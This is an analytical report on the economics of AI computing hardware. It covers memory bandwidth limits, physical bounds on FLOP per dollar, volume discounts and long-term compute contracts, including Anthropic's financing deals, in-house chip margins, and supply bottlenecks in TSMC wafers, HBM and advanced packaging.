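A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. Nvidia's best GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the computing dies. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the peak 16-bit speed of data-centre GPUs grew by 62% a year, but memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out) grew by only about 23%.

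Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. The P100 could move 732 gigabytes per second, so it had to perform about 26 operations on every byte to keep its 16-bit circuits busy. The B200 moves 8,000 gigabytes per second but has to perform about 280 operations per byte.

A training run can meet that requirement only if its matrices are large enough. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. At 16 bits, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes if each number moves only once, so the chip performs n/3 operations per byte. The P100 needed matrices with about 80 rows to reach its peak speed, and the B200 needs nearly 850.

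Large language models contain many matrices bigger than this, so training can still make good use of new chips. Other steps, such as rescaling the values between layers, perform only a few operations on each number. Memory speed limits these steps, so they take up a growing share of training time as the arithmetic gets faster. Utilisation falls unless engineers combine these steps or change the model. *Beam*'s 21% utilisation on the B300, compared with 56% on the H100 in *Deep Ignorance*, fits this pattern, but the two runs differed in too many ways to show that memory was the cause.

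The difference is even larger per dollar. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 16-bit speed per dollar improved by 41% a year, while memory bandwidth per dollar improved by only 7.8%. At that rate, the price of work limited entirely by bandwidth would take about nine years to halve. Shortages of memory chips can slow the decline further by raising the cost of HBM.

Peak figures also overstate how fast a chip can do arithmetic for long periods. Nvidia calculates them at the boost clock, a speed the chip can hold only briefly before it exceeds its power limit and slows down.

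### An upper limit on FLOP per dollar

*GATE* estimates how far the price could ultimately fall with current chip technology, starting from the energy that an operation needs. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum efficiency of conventional silicon chips, accounting for the energy lost in the wires between transistors. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time.

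*GATE* rounds this to 5 × 10¹⁵ and assumes that electricity falls from ten cents per kilowatt-hour to one cent. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10⁸ joules. The limit is then:

(5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule) × (3.6 × 10⁸ joules per dollar) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar

Spread over a ten-year hardware life, this becomes 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times *GATE*'s figure for the H100. The calculation uses electricity as the minimum cost and assumes that the hardware could become as cheap as the electricity.

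Most of the factor of 100,000 comes from sources other than more efficient circuits. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule at its peak, and *GATE* estimates that the limit at 16 bits is 3 × 10¹⁴, about 200 times higher. Moving to 4 bits adds another factor of 16, cheaper electricity a factor of 10, and cheaper hardware relative to electricity a factor of about 5. These factors multiply to more than 100,000 because *GATE* rounds down.

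The factor of 16 looks generous. It assumes that energy use falls with the square of the number of bits, but at the same rated power, the B300 is only about six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. The comparison also measures a 4-bit limit against a 16-bit starting point, so it counts the switch to a smaller number format as a fall in the price of computing. With 16-bit numbers and electricity at today's price, the limit would be about 10²¹, or 1,000 times the H100's level. At 41% growth a year, chips would reach that limit in 20 years, compared with 34 years for *GATE*'s limit.

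Epoch AI is unsure of the calculation because it may not be possible to combine the best energy efficiency with the lowest energy price, and some other obstacle could stop progress first. *GATE* therefore allows a limit anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The choice affects forecasts long before chips reach the limit, because *GATE* makes the rate of hardware progress proportional to the orders of magnitude remaining. After the next tenfold improvement, the limit alone would cut the growth rate by a fifth if it is 10²³, but by a third if it is 10²¹.

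### How much further the same methods can go

Chips are still far from the physical limit, but several past improvements are hard to repeat. Chips have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Matrix instructions have already removed most of the overhead, and in Dally's energy figures, eliminating the rest would save only about a fifth of the energy per operation. Adding more dies makes a chip faster, but the buyer has to pay for the extra silicon unless the manufacturer accepts a lower price per die.

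That makes further progress depend more on better transistors, the slowest of the major sources of improvement in Dally's account. They increase computing per area of silicon by roughly 10% a year, but that figure doesn't account for changes in the price of silicon. Newer processes generally use more expensive wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut dies. If wafer prices also rose by 10% a year, the silicon needed for each operation would get no cheaper.

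Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the past rates will continue, because lower precision and multiple dies are short-term solutions whose returns may soon diminish. Dally is more optimistic and expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement. Even if the full gain reached training budgets, it would sustain growth of 41% a year for less than seven years.

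## What large buyers save by buying, building and designing at scale

A developer can also get more computing per dollar by buying on a larger scale, without waiting for better chips. These economies of scale have four main sources. Large customers negotiate discounts and receive new chips early. They own clusters, or sign contracts for four or five years, instead of renting by the hour. A few design their own chips, which avoids a chip seller's profit margin. Manufacturers also get better at making a chip as they produce more of it.

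Most of the contracts are confidential, so the published savings figures are largely analysts' estimates, many of them from only two organisations, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI.

### Discounts and early allocation

The evidence for volume discounts consists of reports of what different customers paid, which Epoch AI collected for its database of AI chip sales. SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 a hyperscaler (one of the few companies that run very large data centres) paid about $23,700 per GPU for an H100 server. Publicly listed servers generally cost about $35,000 per GPU, almost 50% more.

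The difference is much smaller among large customers. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs cost hyperscalers $3.2 million and specialist GPU cloud companies $3.5 million, or 9% more. Apple, a small buyer of AI chips by hyperscaler standards, reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for a rack of the newer GB300, which HSBC estimated at $3 million. But HSBC's estimate for the GB200 rack was also well below SemiAnalysis's, so part of Apple's apparent premium may reflect disagreement between analysts.

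A large customer can also get better terms by threatening to buy elsewhere. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, claim that OpenAI cut the cost of its entire Nvidia fleet by about 30% before it had deployed a single TPU, Google's in-house AI chip. At that saving, the same budget would buy about 43% more computing. The figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate, and neither OpenAI nor Nvidia has published it. The analysts also think that Nvidia protects its position by investing in AI developers instead of cutting prices. If so, the 30% differs from an ordinary discount because Nvidia receives shares in return for its money.

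Early access to a new chip can be worth more than a discount. By Epoch AI's spending-weighted index, a customer who could get only H100s in the last quarter of 2024 paid nearly twice as much for the same computing as one who could get the new GB200. It is less clear how Nvidia decides whom to serve first. Patel and colleagues believe that loyalty matters as well as order size. They describe specialist cloud companies choosing between hosting TPUs and their allocation of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

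### Owning a cluster or renting it for years

On the earlier figures, an H100 with its server and network cost its owner $1.73 an hour, while a one-year rental cost $2.35. The owner avoids paying the provider's profit but still pays the running costs and bears the loss if the chips sit idle or go out of date. A contract of four or five years is a compromise in which the developer still pays the provider a profit but takes on the risk of idle machines, so the provider can charge less per hour.

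According to SemiAnalysis, these contracts usually last five years and cover clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts or more, enough for about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 GPUs. The developer helps choose the storage, networking and processors, and normally rents bare machines and runs its own software on them. The provider can fill a whole site with one sale instead of dozens. Some customers also prepay part of the price. Prepayments above 20% used to be unusual for contracts this long but became more common as the market tightened in 2026.

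The contract also helps the provider borrow, because a lender can see several years of fixed income. The provider can take out a loan that ends when the contract does. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and resells the computing to the AI developer, so the lender relies on the hyperscaler's credit and charges less interest. SemiAnalysis estimates that most providers still earn a return of 10% to 20% a year on these projects.

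It is hard to tell how much of the saving reaches the developer. SemiAnalysis tracks rental prices for terms from three months to five years but publishes only the one-year H100 price. Cottier and colleagues' price quotes for three-year commitments are evidence of a discount, but they don't show how large it is at five years.

Developers give up considerable flexibility in exchange. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the AI developer Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, but Anthropic must make them whether or not it uses that capacity. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, based on an earlier draft of the filing, reports that Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends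 less than the minimum with Google by July 2033. The Amazon agreement, which runs to April 2036, has similar terms, but Anthropic can cancel most of the capacity in its agreements with Elon Musk's xAI with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic also leases chips directly. It has no credit rating, and banks won't lend it enough to buy them. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Morgan Stanley helped set up a company that buys TPUs with outside investors' money and leases them to Anthropic. The company's first purchase was about one gigawatt of TPUs for $35 billion, of which Broadcom, the chips' supplier, guaranteed about $30 billion.

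A second deal, worth $63 billion, has a more limited guarantee, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if Anthropic still owed $10 billion and the chips sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $2.75 billion. The lenders' risk therefore depends on the resale value of the chips. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them. This may make TPUs more expensive to finance, even though they are cheaper.

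Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its lease payments. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest compounds, so Anthropic doesn't pay it in cash as it accrues. The rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On an ordinary five-year loan with equal yearly payments, that increase would raise each payment by 11%.

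The biggest danger for the developer is paying for capacity it doesn't need. A 30% discount saves nothing if the developer uses only 70% of the capacity it pays for. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its compute bills are largely fixed. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered, more than twice its annual revenue at the mid-2026 rate.

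### Designing chips and avoiding the seller's margin

A seller's gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. The price follows from the two:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges about four times what a chip costs to make. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's margin at about 60%, so Google pays about 2.5 times the production cost. Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and does more of the work itself. SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chip costs about $4,000. Its rated speed is two-thirds that of an H100, which sells for more than $20,000.

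In-house chips score high in Epoch AI's index because of these low costs. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, which scores 1.00, Nvidia's GB300 scored 2.33 in late 2025, Trainium2 4.38 and Google's TPU v6e 5.88. But the comparison favors the last two, because the index prices them at close to procurement cost and leaves out the further margin that Amazon's and Google's cloud customers pay.

In the index, the TPU v6e offers 3.3 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB200, which contains the B200, but at production cost its advantage over the B200 is only about 1.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates from the prices of silicon, memory and packaging that the TPU costs about $1,750 to make and the B200 about $6,400. At those costs, the TPU would score about 14 and the B200 about 9. Most of the TPU's advantage in the index therefore comes from the lower margin rather than from lower production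 costs.

Designing chips to avoid the seller's margin saves money only at a large scale, because a company has to hire chip designers and write software before it has any chips to use. If that work cost $1 billion, it would add $10,000 to each of 100,000 chips, but only about $700 to each of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had installed by early 2026. The index excludes these costs. A company's design can also turn out worse than the chips on the market, and Patel and colleagues describe Microsoft's chip programme as struggling.

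### What outside buyers pay for TPUs

Google used to keep its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, but it now also sells them as hardware, so we can estimate how much of its cost advantage outsiders get. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs worth "tens of billions of dollars", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025). Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 TPU v7 chips in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, and rent another 600,000 from Google for $42 billion. They put the rental price at $1.60 per chip-hour, which matches the $42 billion if the contract lasts five years.

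Two other sources imply a similar or higher purchase price. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPUs for $84 billion in 2027, at a gross margin of 30%. That is about $26,000 per chip, assuming roughly a million chips per gigawatt. The $35 billion purchase reported by the Financial Times comes to about $35,000 per chip, but it may include more networking or newer chips.

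A GB200 in its rack costs $44,000 to $49,000, and Patel and colleagues say that the TPU v7 has about 10% less peak speed. If a TPU v7 costs $25,000, it provides about 60% to 75% more peak speed per dollar than the GB200. If it costs $35,000, it provides 13% to 26% more. Both advantages are far smaller than the 3.3-fold difference between the TPU v6e and the GB200 in the index.

Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, compare the full hourly cost of owning each chip, including power and the data centre. They put Google's own cost for a TPU v7 at $1.03 per hour. They tested the chips on running trained models, but the hourly cost of ownership is the same for training. Their results for tokens per dollar imply the other ownership costs in the table. The last column assumes 40% utilisation and a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is about right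 for all three chips.

| Chip and who pays | Dollars per chip-hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v7, Google | 1.03 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| TPU v7, outside buyer | 1.21 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| TPU v7, Anthropic renting from Google | 1.60 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| B200, owner | 1.73 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| B300, owner | 2.26 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

On these estimates, an outside buyer pays 17% more than Google, but Anthropic's rental price is 55% higher than Google's cost. The rental estimate dates from November 2025 and the others from September 2026, so part of that difference may be due to timing. All five estimates come from SemiAnalysis's cost models.

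Patel and colleagues claim a larger saving for training, calculating that Anthropic pays 52% less per useful operation on rented TPUs than it would on the GB300. But they assume that Anthropic reaches 40% utilisation on TPUs and 30% on Nvidia's chips, citing its engineering skill and Google's more realistic peak speeds. With equal utilisation, their figures give a saving of 37%. A developer without engineers who know TPUs well might get less than 30% utilisation from them, and at 19% it would save nothing.

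### Learning in manufacturing

Manufacturers get better at making a product with practice. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost of unit n = cost of first unit × n⁻ᵇ

The learning rate is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, so costs fall by 20% per doubling when b is 0.32. In chipmaking, much of the learning raises yield, the share of dies that work. If yield rises from 60% to 80%, the silicon for each working die costs 25% less.

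The best-known study of learning in semiconductors is Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow's 1994 paper on memory chips. They followed seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20%. Firms learned three times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit of a competitor's, and little of the learning carried over from one generation to the next.

A big buyer of AI chips may not benefit in the same way, for several reasons. The firms Irwin and Klenow studied made their own chips and competed with one another, whereas Nvidia, Google and Amazon all have their chips made by one company, TSMC of Taiwan. What TSMC learns about a manufacturing process from Google's orders also helps it make Nvidia's chips, so Google gains little over its rivals except for lessons specific to its own design. TSMC can also keep part of the saving as profit because its customers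 have few alternatives. Finally, new designs arrive every year or two, which leaves less time to learn how to make each one.

H100 prices allow a rough check of the learning curve. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia had sold about 0.9 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2023 and about 4.3 million by late 2025, or 2.3 doublings. A learning rate of 20% would have cut the production cost by 40%, but the estimated price fell by only 13%, from $30,000 to $26,000. The learning curve may still hold, since the H200 has more memory and Nvidia may have kept the savings, but buyers can't count on lower production costs to bring lower prices.

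In early 2026, an analyst suggested to Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, that the margin on the company's AI chips had fallen to between 45% and 50%. Tan replied that yields and costs had improved enough to keep it close to the margin on Broadcom's other chips. His reply suggests that Broadcom kept at least part of the savings from those improvements instead of passing them on to Google.

### Why costs can rise with size

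*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers the ten fastest AI systems at each point from 2019 to 2025. Their speed grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost 1.9-fold, so speed per dollar rose by about 32% a year. That is no faster than for AI chips in general, even though the number of chips in each system grew by 60% a year. But the researchers estimated most of the costs from typical chip prices, which would hide any discount for large buyers.

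Larger clusters can need more networking per chip, because once there are more chips than one layer of switches can connect, the operator has to add another layer, with more cables and optical parts. Google avoids some of this by linking each TPU directly to six neighbours, in groups of up to 9,216 chips. According to Epoch AI, networking fell from 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the 2023 financial year to 11% in 2025, then rose to 16% in the first nine months of 2026, so Nvidia's revenue doesn't show a steady increase in networking costs. These figures cover only the equipment that Nvidia sells.

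Failures are a more obvious problem, because a training run usually needs all its chips at once and one fault can leave thousands idle. Suppose each rack of 64 TPUs works 99.9% of the time. A group of 2,048 chips needs 32 working racks and would have them all 97% of the time, but a group of 8,192 needs 128 and would have them all only 88% of the time. Google can replace a failed rack by redirecting the optical links to a spare, but the spare costs money. Patel and colleagues report that Google runs its chips below their limits to reduce failures, and that the benefit of larger groups still diminishes as they approach 8,000 chips.

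Very large sites also need their own power supply. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts, and Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the largest systems double roughly every year. Developers increasingly have to pay for grid upgrades as well as electricity. Anthropic has promised to cover the full cost of the upgrades its data centres need and to bring new power generation online, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

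Delays in getting electricity cost buyers more than high electricity prices do. Doubling the price of electricity would add only 3% to the H100's rental price of $2.35. But if chips with a four-year working life wait six months for a connection, the hardware cost of each useful operation rises by 14%. Large buyers don't necessarily get power sooner. Patel and colleagues say that power is Google's main bottleneck, partly because it can take up to three years to agree a contract with a new data-centre supplier. Google has instead guaranteed the rent of smaller companies that already have power, including former cryptocurrency miners. The Decoder reports that Google could owe up to $44 billion if all of them defaulted.

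Finally, a buyer can be so large that its own orders raise the market price. How much depends on its share of purchases and on supply elasticity, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. If every buyer pays the same price and the others don't cut their orders, then:

cost of one more chip = market price × (1 + buyer's share ÷ supply elasticity)

The second term is the price increase on all the chips the buyer was already going to purchase. For a buyer with 20% of the market and a supply elasticity of 1, an extra chip effectively costs 20% more than its price. If the elasticity is 0.5, it costs 40% more. A buyer with a negligible share pays only the market price.

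The evidence for this effect is indirect. Broadcom has committed to $128 billion of purchases through 2028, and the Financial Times' sources say nearly all of it is for TPUs, many of them for Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* reports that Google faces supply shortages. In the rental market, SemiAnalysis found that the largest developers were renewing their H100 contracts and also signing shorter ones, which left less capacity for everyone else. Fixed-price contracts protect those developers from part of the resulting rise in rental prices, so much of it falls on smaller customers.

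## Why chip production cannot quickly follow demand

A large order raises prices more when suppliers are slow to increase production, as AI chip suppliers are. A factory for advanced chips takes years to build, very few companies can run one, and its output is of no use without matching supplies of other components. The number of AI chips made in a given year therefore depends mostly on what a few manufacturers invested several years earlier. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that chip production became the tightest limit on AI computing in 2026. CNAS uses the shortage to argue for restricting chip exports to China, but its supply figures come mostly from industry analysts and company statements.

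### From silicon to a running data centre

Even if every factory had spare capacity, an extra order for AI chips would take about four months to fill. TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, processes logic wafers in a fab, or chip factory, and cuts them into computing dies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the memory. They make HBM, the fast memory used in AI chips, by stacking eight or more layers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, on a base die that controls them. Advanced packaging then joins the computing dies and the HBM into one chip. Epoch AI estimates that the dies go through the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and through packaging about eight weeks before.

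The chips then go into servers, which also need ordinary DRAM. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026), each server processor in Nvidia's Rubin generation comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as before. Finally, the servers need a building with power and cooling.

An AI chip needs dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, so whichever is scarcest limits output. Suppose there are enough dies for 100,000 chips, enough HBM for 80,000 and enough packaging capacity for 90,000. Manufacturers can finish only 80,000 chips, and more dies would not raise that number. If memory makers then raise HBM output by 25%, chip output rises by only 12.5%, to 90,000, because packaging becomes the new limit.

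### How long each stage takes to expand

| Stage | How fast it can expand | When it was a main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Two to four years for a new fab, sometimes longer | 2026 |
| HBM | Several years for a new memory fab | 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | Capacity grew almost fivefold in two years | 2023, and again by mid-2026 |
| Data centres and power | About two years for a gigawatt site | Much of 2024 and 2025 |

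Fabs take so long to build mainly because of their clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC has no clean-room space left, so it has to construct new buildings before it can install more machines.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production takes more than five years. This longer figure applies to a new generation of technology or a new competitor. A company that already has a working process needs only two to four years for another fab.

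Packaging expanded much faster. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI collected estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Other companies can also do some of the work. Nvidia has used the packaging firm Amkor, and Google and Amazon are adopting a competing method from Intel.

Data centres take about as long to build as the most quickly built fabs, but many more companies can build them. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes 2.1 years.

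### Why the tightest stage moves

Packaging was the main limit in 2023, when demand for the H100 surged and TSMC had little capacity for joining dies to HBM. As TSMC expanded, more chips became available, and in 2024 and 2025 AI companies' most common shortage was electricity to run them. By early 2026, chips were the main limit again. CNAS quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was now chips. In March his colleague Brad Lightcap said it was memory.

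In 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited how many AI chips the industry could make, while power limited how many of them a given company could switch on. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, and concluded that packaging and HBM were the main limits on production. A high share is only indirect evidence of a shortage, because it shows that AI companies had few other customers left to take capacity from, but not that the production lines were full.

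The main constraint also differs between companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, shortly before OpenAI said its constraint had shifted to chips. When companies expect to run short of power, they order fewer chips, and chipmakers respond to the lower demand by building less. There may then be too few chips once the power is available.

Packaging was a problem again by July 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues had described it as "tight but easing", partly because TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafers could fill. But in July, Wei said on TSMC's call that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he would welcome Intel's alternative. Analysts had already cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of packaging. Since TSMC sizes its packaging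 capacity to match its wafer production, neither stage has much spare capacity when demand exceeds the plan.

### Logic wafers

The wafer shortage is worst for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is one generation behind its newest, 2-nanometre process. Until 2025, most of the 3-nanometre output went into phones and personal computers, while Nvidia's AI chips used an older process. In 2026, Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved their main AI chip families to 3 nanometres at almost the same time, with Rubin, TPU v7 and Trainium3. AMD had already moved. The processors and network switches used with these chips are also made on the 3-nanometre process.

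CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late 2025. Utilisation here is measured against a factory's planned output, so it can exceed 100% if the operator delays maintenance or moves some production steps to other fabs. CNAS cites Chiam and colleagues for these figures, but they wrote in March that they expected utilisation to pass 100% in the second half of 2026, so "near 100%" is the safer description of the first half. Either way, TSMC had almost no spare capacity, and it reportedly turned down requests for more from Nvidia and Broadcom.

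In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but would now do so for its 3-nanometre process. The company is also converting 5-nanometre machines to the newer process. Sohail (2026) reported in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* that output had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month by June but still fell short of demand.

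A new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and one in Arizona in the third quarter. A second new fab in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. Output rises gradually after production starts, so most of the extra wafers will arrive in 2028 or later. Switching to the 2-nanometre process would not easily relieve the shortage, since customers have booked its capacity through 2028, according to CNAS.

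### Memory

HBM is scarce partly because it uses so much silicon. CNAS reports that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues put the ratio at about three, rising to nearly four with the generation introduced in 2026. At a ratio of three, a memory maker has to give up three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each extra gigabyte of HBM.

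Their other figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the memory that customers want in 2026, measured in bits. Because HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as other memory, it needs about 22% to 28% of the wafers.

Demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is rising faster than the number of AI chips, because each new generation of chip carries more of it. Nvidia raised the memory per chip by 50% between the first Blackwell chips and Rubin, and plans to roughly quadruple it for Rubin Ultra. Nvidia also wants faster HBM, which memory makers have struggled to produce without too many defects. In the past, they met higher demand partly by fitting more bits on each wafer, but CNAS says this progress has stalled over the past decade.

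Ordinary DRAM has also become scarce, and some prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. This has weakened the incentive to make HBM, which used to be much more profitable. HBM prices are set by contract, and by early 2026 the profit margin on ordinary DRAM had matched or exceeded the margin on some HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues expect AI chip companies to have to pay more for extra HBM, probably when they negotiate their 2027 contracts.

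The shortage also affects data centres by making servers more expensive and harder to buy. SemiAnalysis reports that memory costs raised server prices so much that some operators delayed or abandoned installations in early 2026. Meta said it would keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough.

### Why producers hold back

Manufacturers could have started building more fabs in 2023, when the AI boom was already visible. But TSMC and the large memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025. If TSMC had started a fab in 2023 and taken two to four years to build it, the fab would have opened between 2025 and 2027.

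Chip manufacturers' caution comes partly from the shortage of 2020 to 2022. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies expected a recession and cancelled chip orders, so the manufacturers gave the capacity to other customers. When demand recovered, carmakers couldn't get it back. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and the car industry lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021.

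When chips were scarce, buyers ordered more than they needed. Suppose a company needs 100 chips but expects to receive only half of what it orders, so it orders 200. If the manufacturer expands enough to deliver all 200, the company takes 100 and cancels the rest, leaving half of that capacity idle. According to CNAS, many customers did this at once, and manufacturers that had expanded to meet the inflated orders ended up with excess capacity and heavy losses.

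High memory prices encourage every producer to build fabs, the fabs open together several years later, and prices collapse. This cycle has repeated many times, reducing the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. The latest downturn came at a bad time for AI companies because memory makers, which were losing money in 2023 and 2024, cut investment just before demand for HBM rose sharply.

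TSMC faces a similar risk with fewer customers to spread it over. It pays for the idle fab if it builds too much, while its customers bear much of the cost, in lost sales, if it builds too little. CNAS quotes Wei as saying he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless expansion would be a disaster for the company. On TSMC's July call, he said he believed each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Each customer may sincerely expect to take market share from the others, but they can't all succeed. TSMC therefore plans for less than the total and checks the progress of customers' data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage.

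TSMC has also chosen not to raise prices as far as the market would allow. Wei said that his customers couldn't survive a fourfold or fivefold increase. At current prices, demand exceeds supply, so TSMC has to decide which customers get its wafers. CNAS reports that it reserves capacity for dependable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Chiam and colleagues say that AI companies get clear priority over consumer electronics, while Wei denies favouring any customer. The CNAS and Chiam accounts are compatible if Apple keeps a basic allocation while AI companies get most of the growth in capacity.

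### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

Until recently, AI companies could grow quickly even when total chip production didn't. They paid more than phone and computer makers and took over production slots that already existed. This works well while AI is a small part of the market. The limit is:

largest possible growth in AI wafers = growth in total capacity ÷ AI's current share

Without new fabs, an industry that uses 12% of the wafers can increase its wafer supply more than eightfold by outbidding all other buyers. An industry that already uses 60% can increase its supply by a factor of only 1.7, and one that uses 86% by a factor of less than 1.2.

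Analysts report that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of all 3- to 5-nanometre dies in 2025. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026, and their model projects 86% for 2027. The jump from 12% to 60% overstates how much AI production grew, because the first figure covers a wider range of processes and the second also includes processors and network chips. Still, AI companies have less and less capacity left to take from other buyers, because most new AI chips now need the 3-nanometre process, where AI companies are already the largest customers.

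TSMC's revenue has also shifted from phones towards high-performance computing, which includes AI. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, phones fell from 26% to 22% of its revenue, while high-performance computing rose from 61% to 66%.

AI chips could still take some of the wafer capacity that phone makers use. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, Chiam and colleagues calculate, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. The additional TPUs would equal half of the three million chips in the revised forecast for Google. Weak sales may force phone makers to give up some wafers, since analysts cited by CNAS expect expensive memory to shrink the smartphone market by 13% in 2026 and the PC market by 11%. But the extra dies would be useful only if there were also enough HBM and packaging for them.

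A drop in consumer device shipments would free only limited capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A 25% drop would free about 7% of all DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit, so the freed wafers would make only 20% to 27% more HBM. Chiam and colleagues consider a drop of 10% to 15% more likely and think memory makers have already planned for it.

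### How fast AI chip supply is growing

Despite these limits, supply is still growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 update. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as Nvidia increased production of the H100 from a low starting point.

CNAS gives a higher rate, with AI computing production growing "at over three times per year". Its figure probably includes 2023, though the text doesn't state the period. One year of sixfold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth compound to an average of about 3.3-fold a year, which would explain the difference. The lower rate is the better guide for projections because it excludes the unusual growth of 2023. Over two years, quarterly sales of computing power would increase about sixfold at the lower rate and about elevenfold at 3.3-fold a year.

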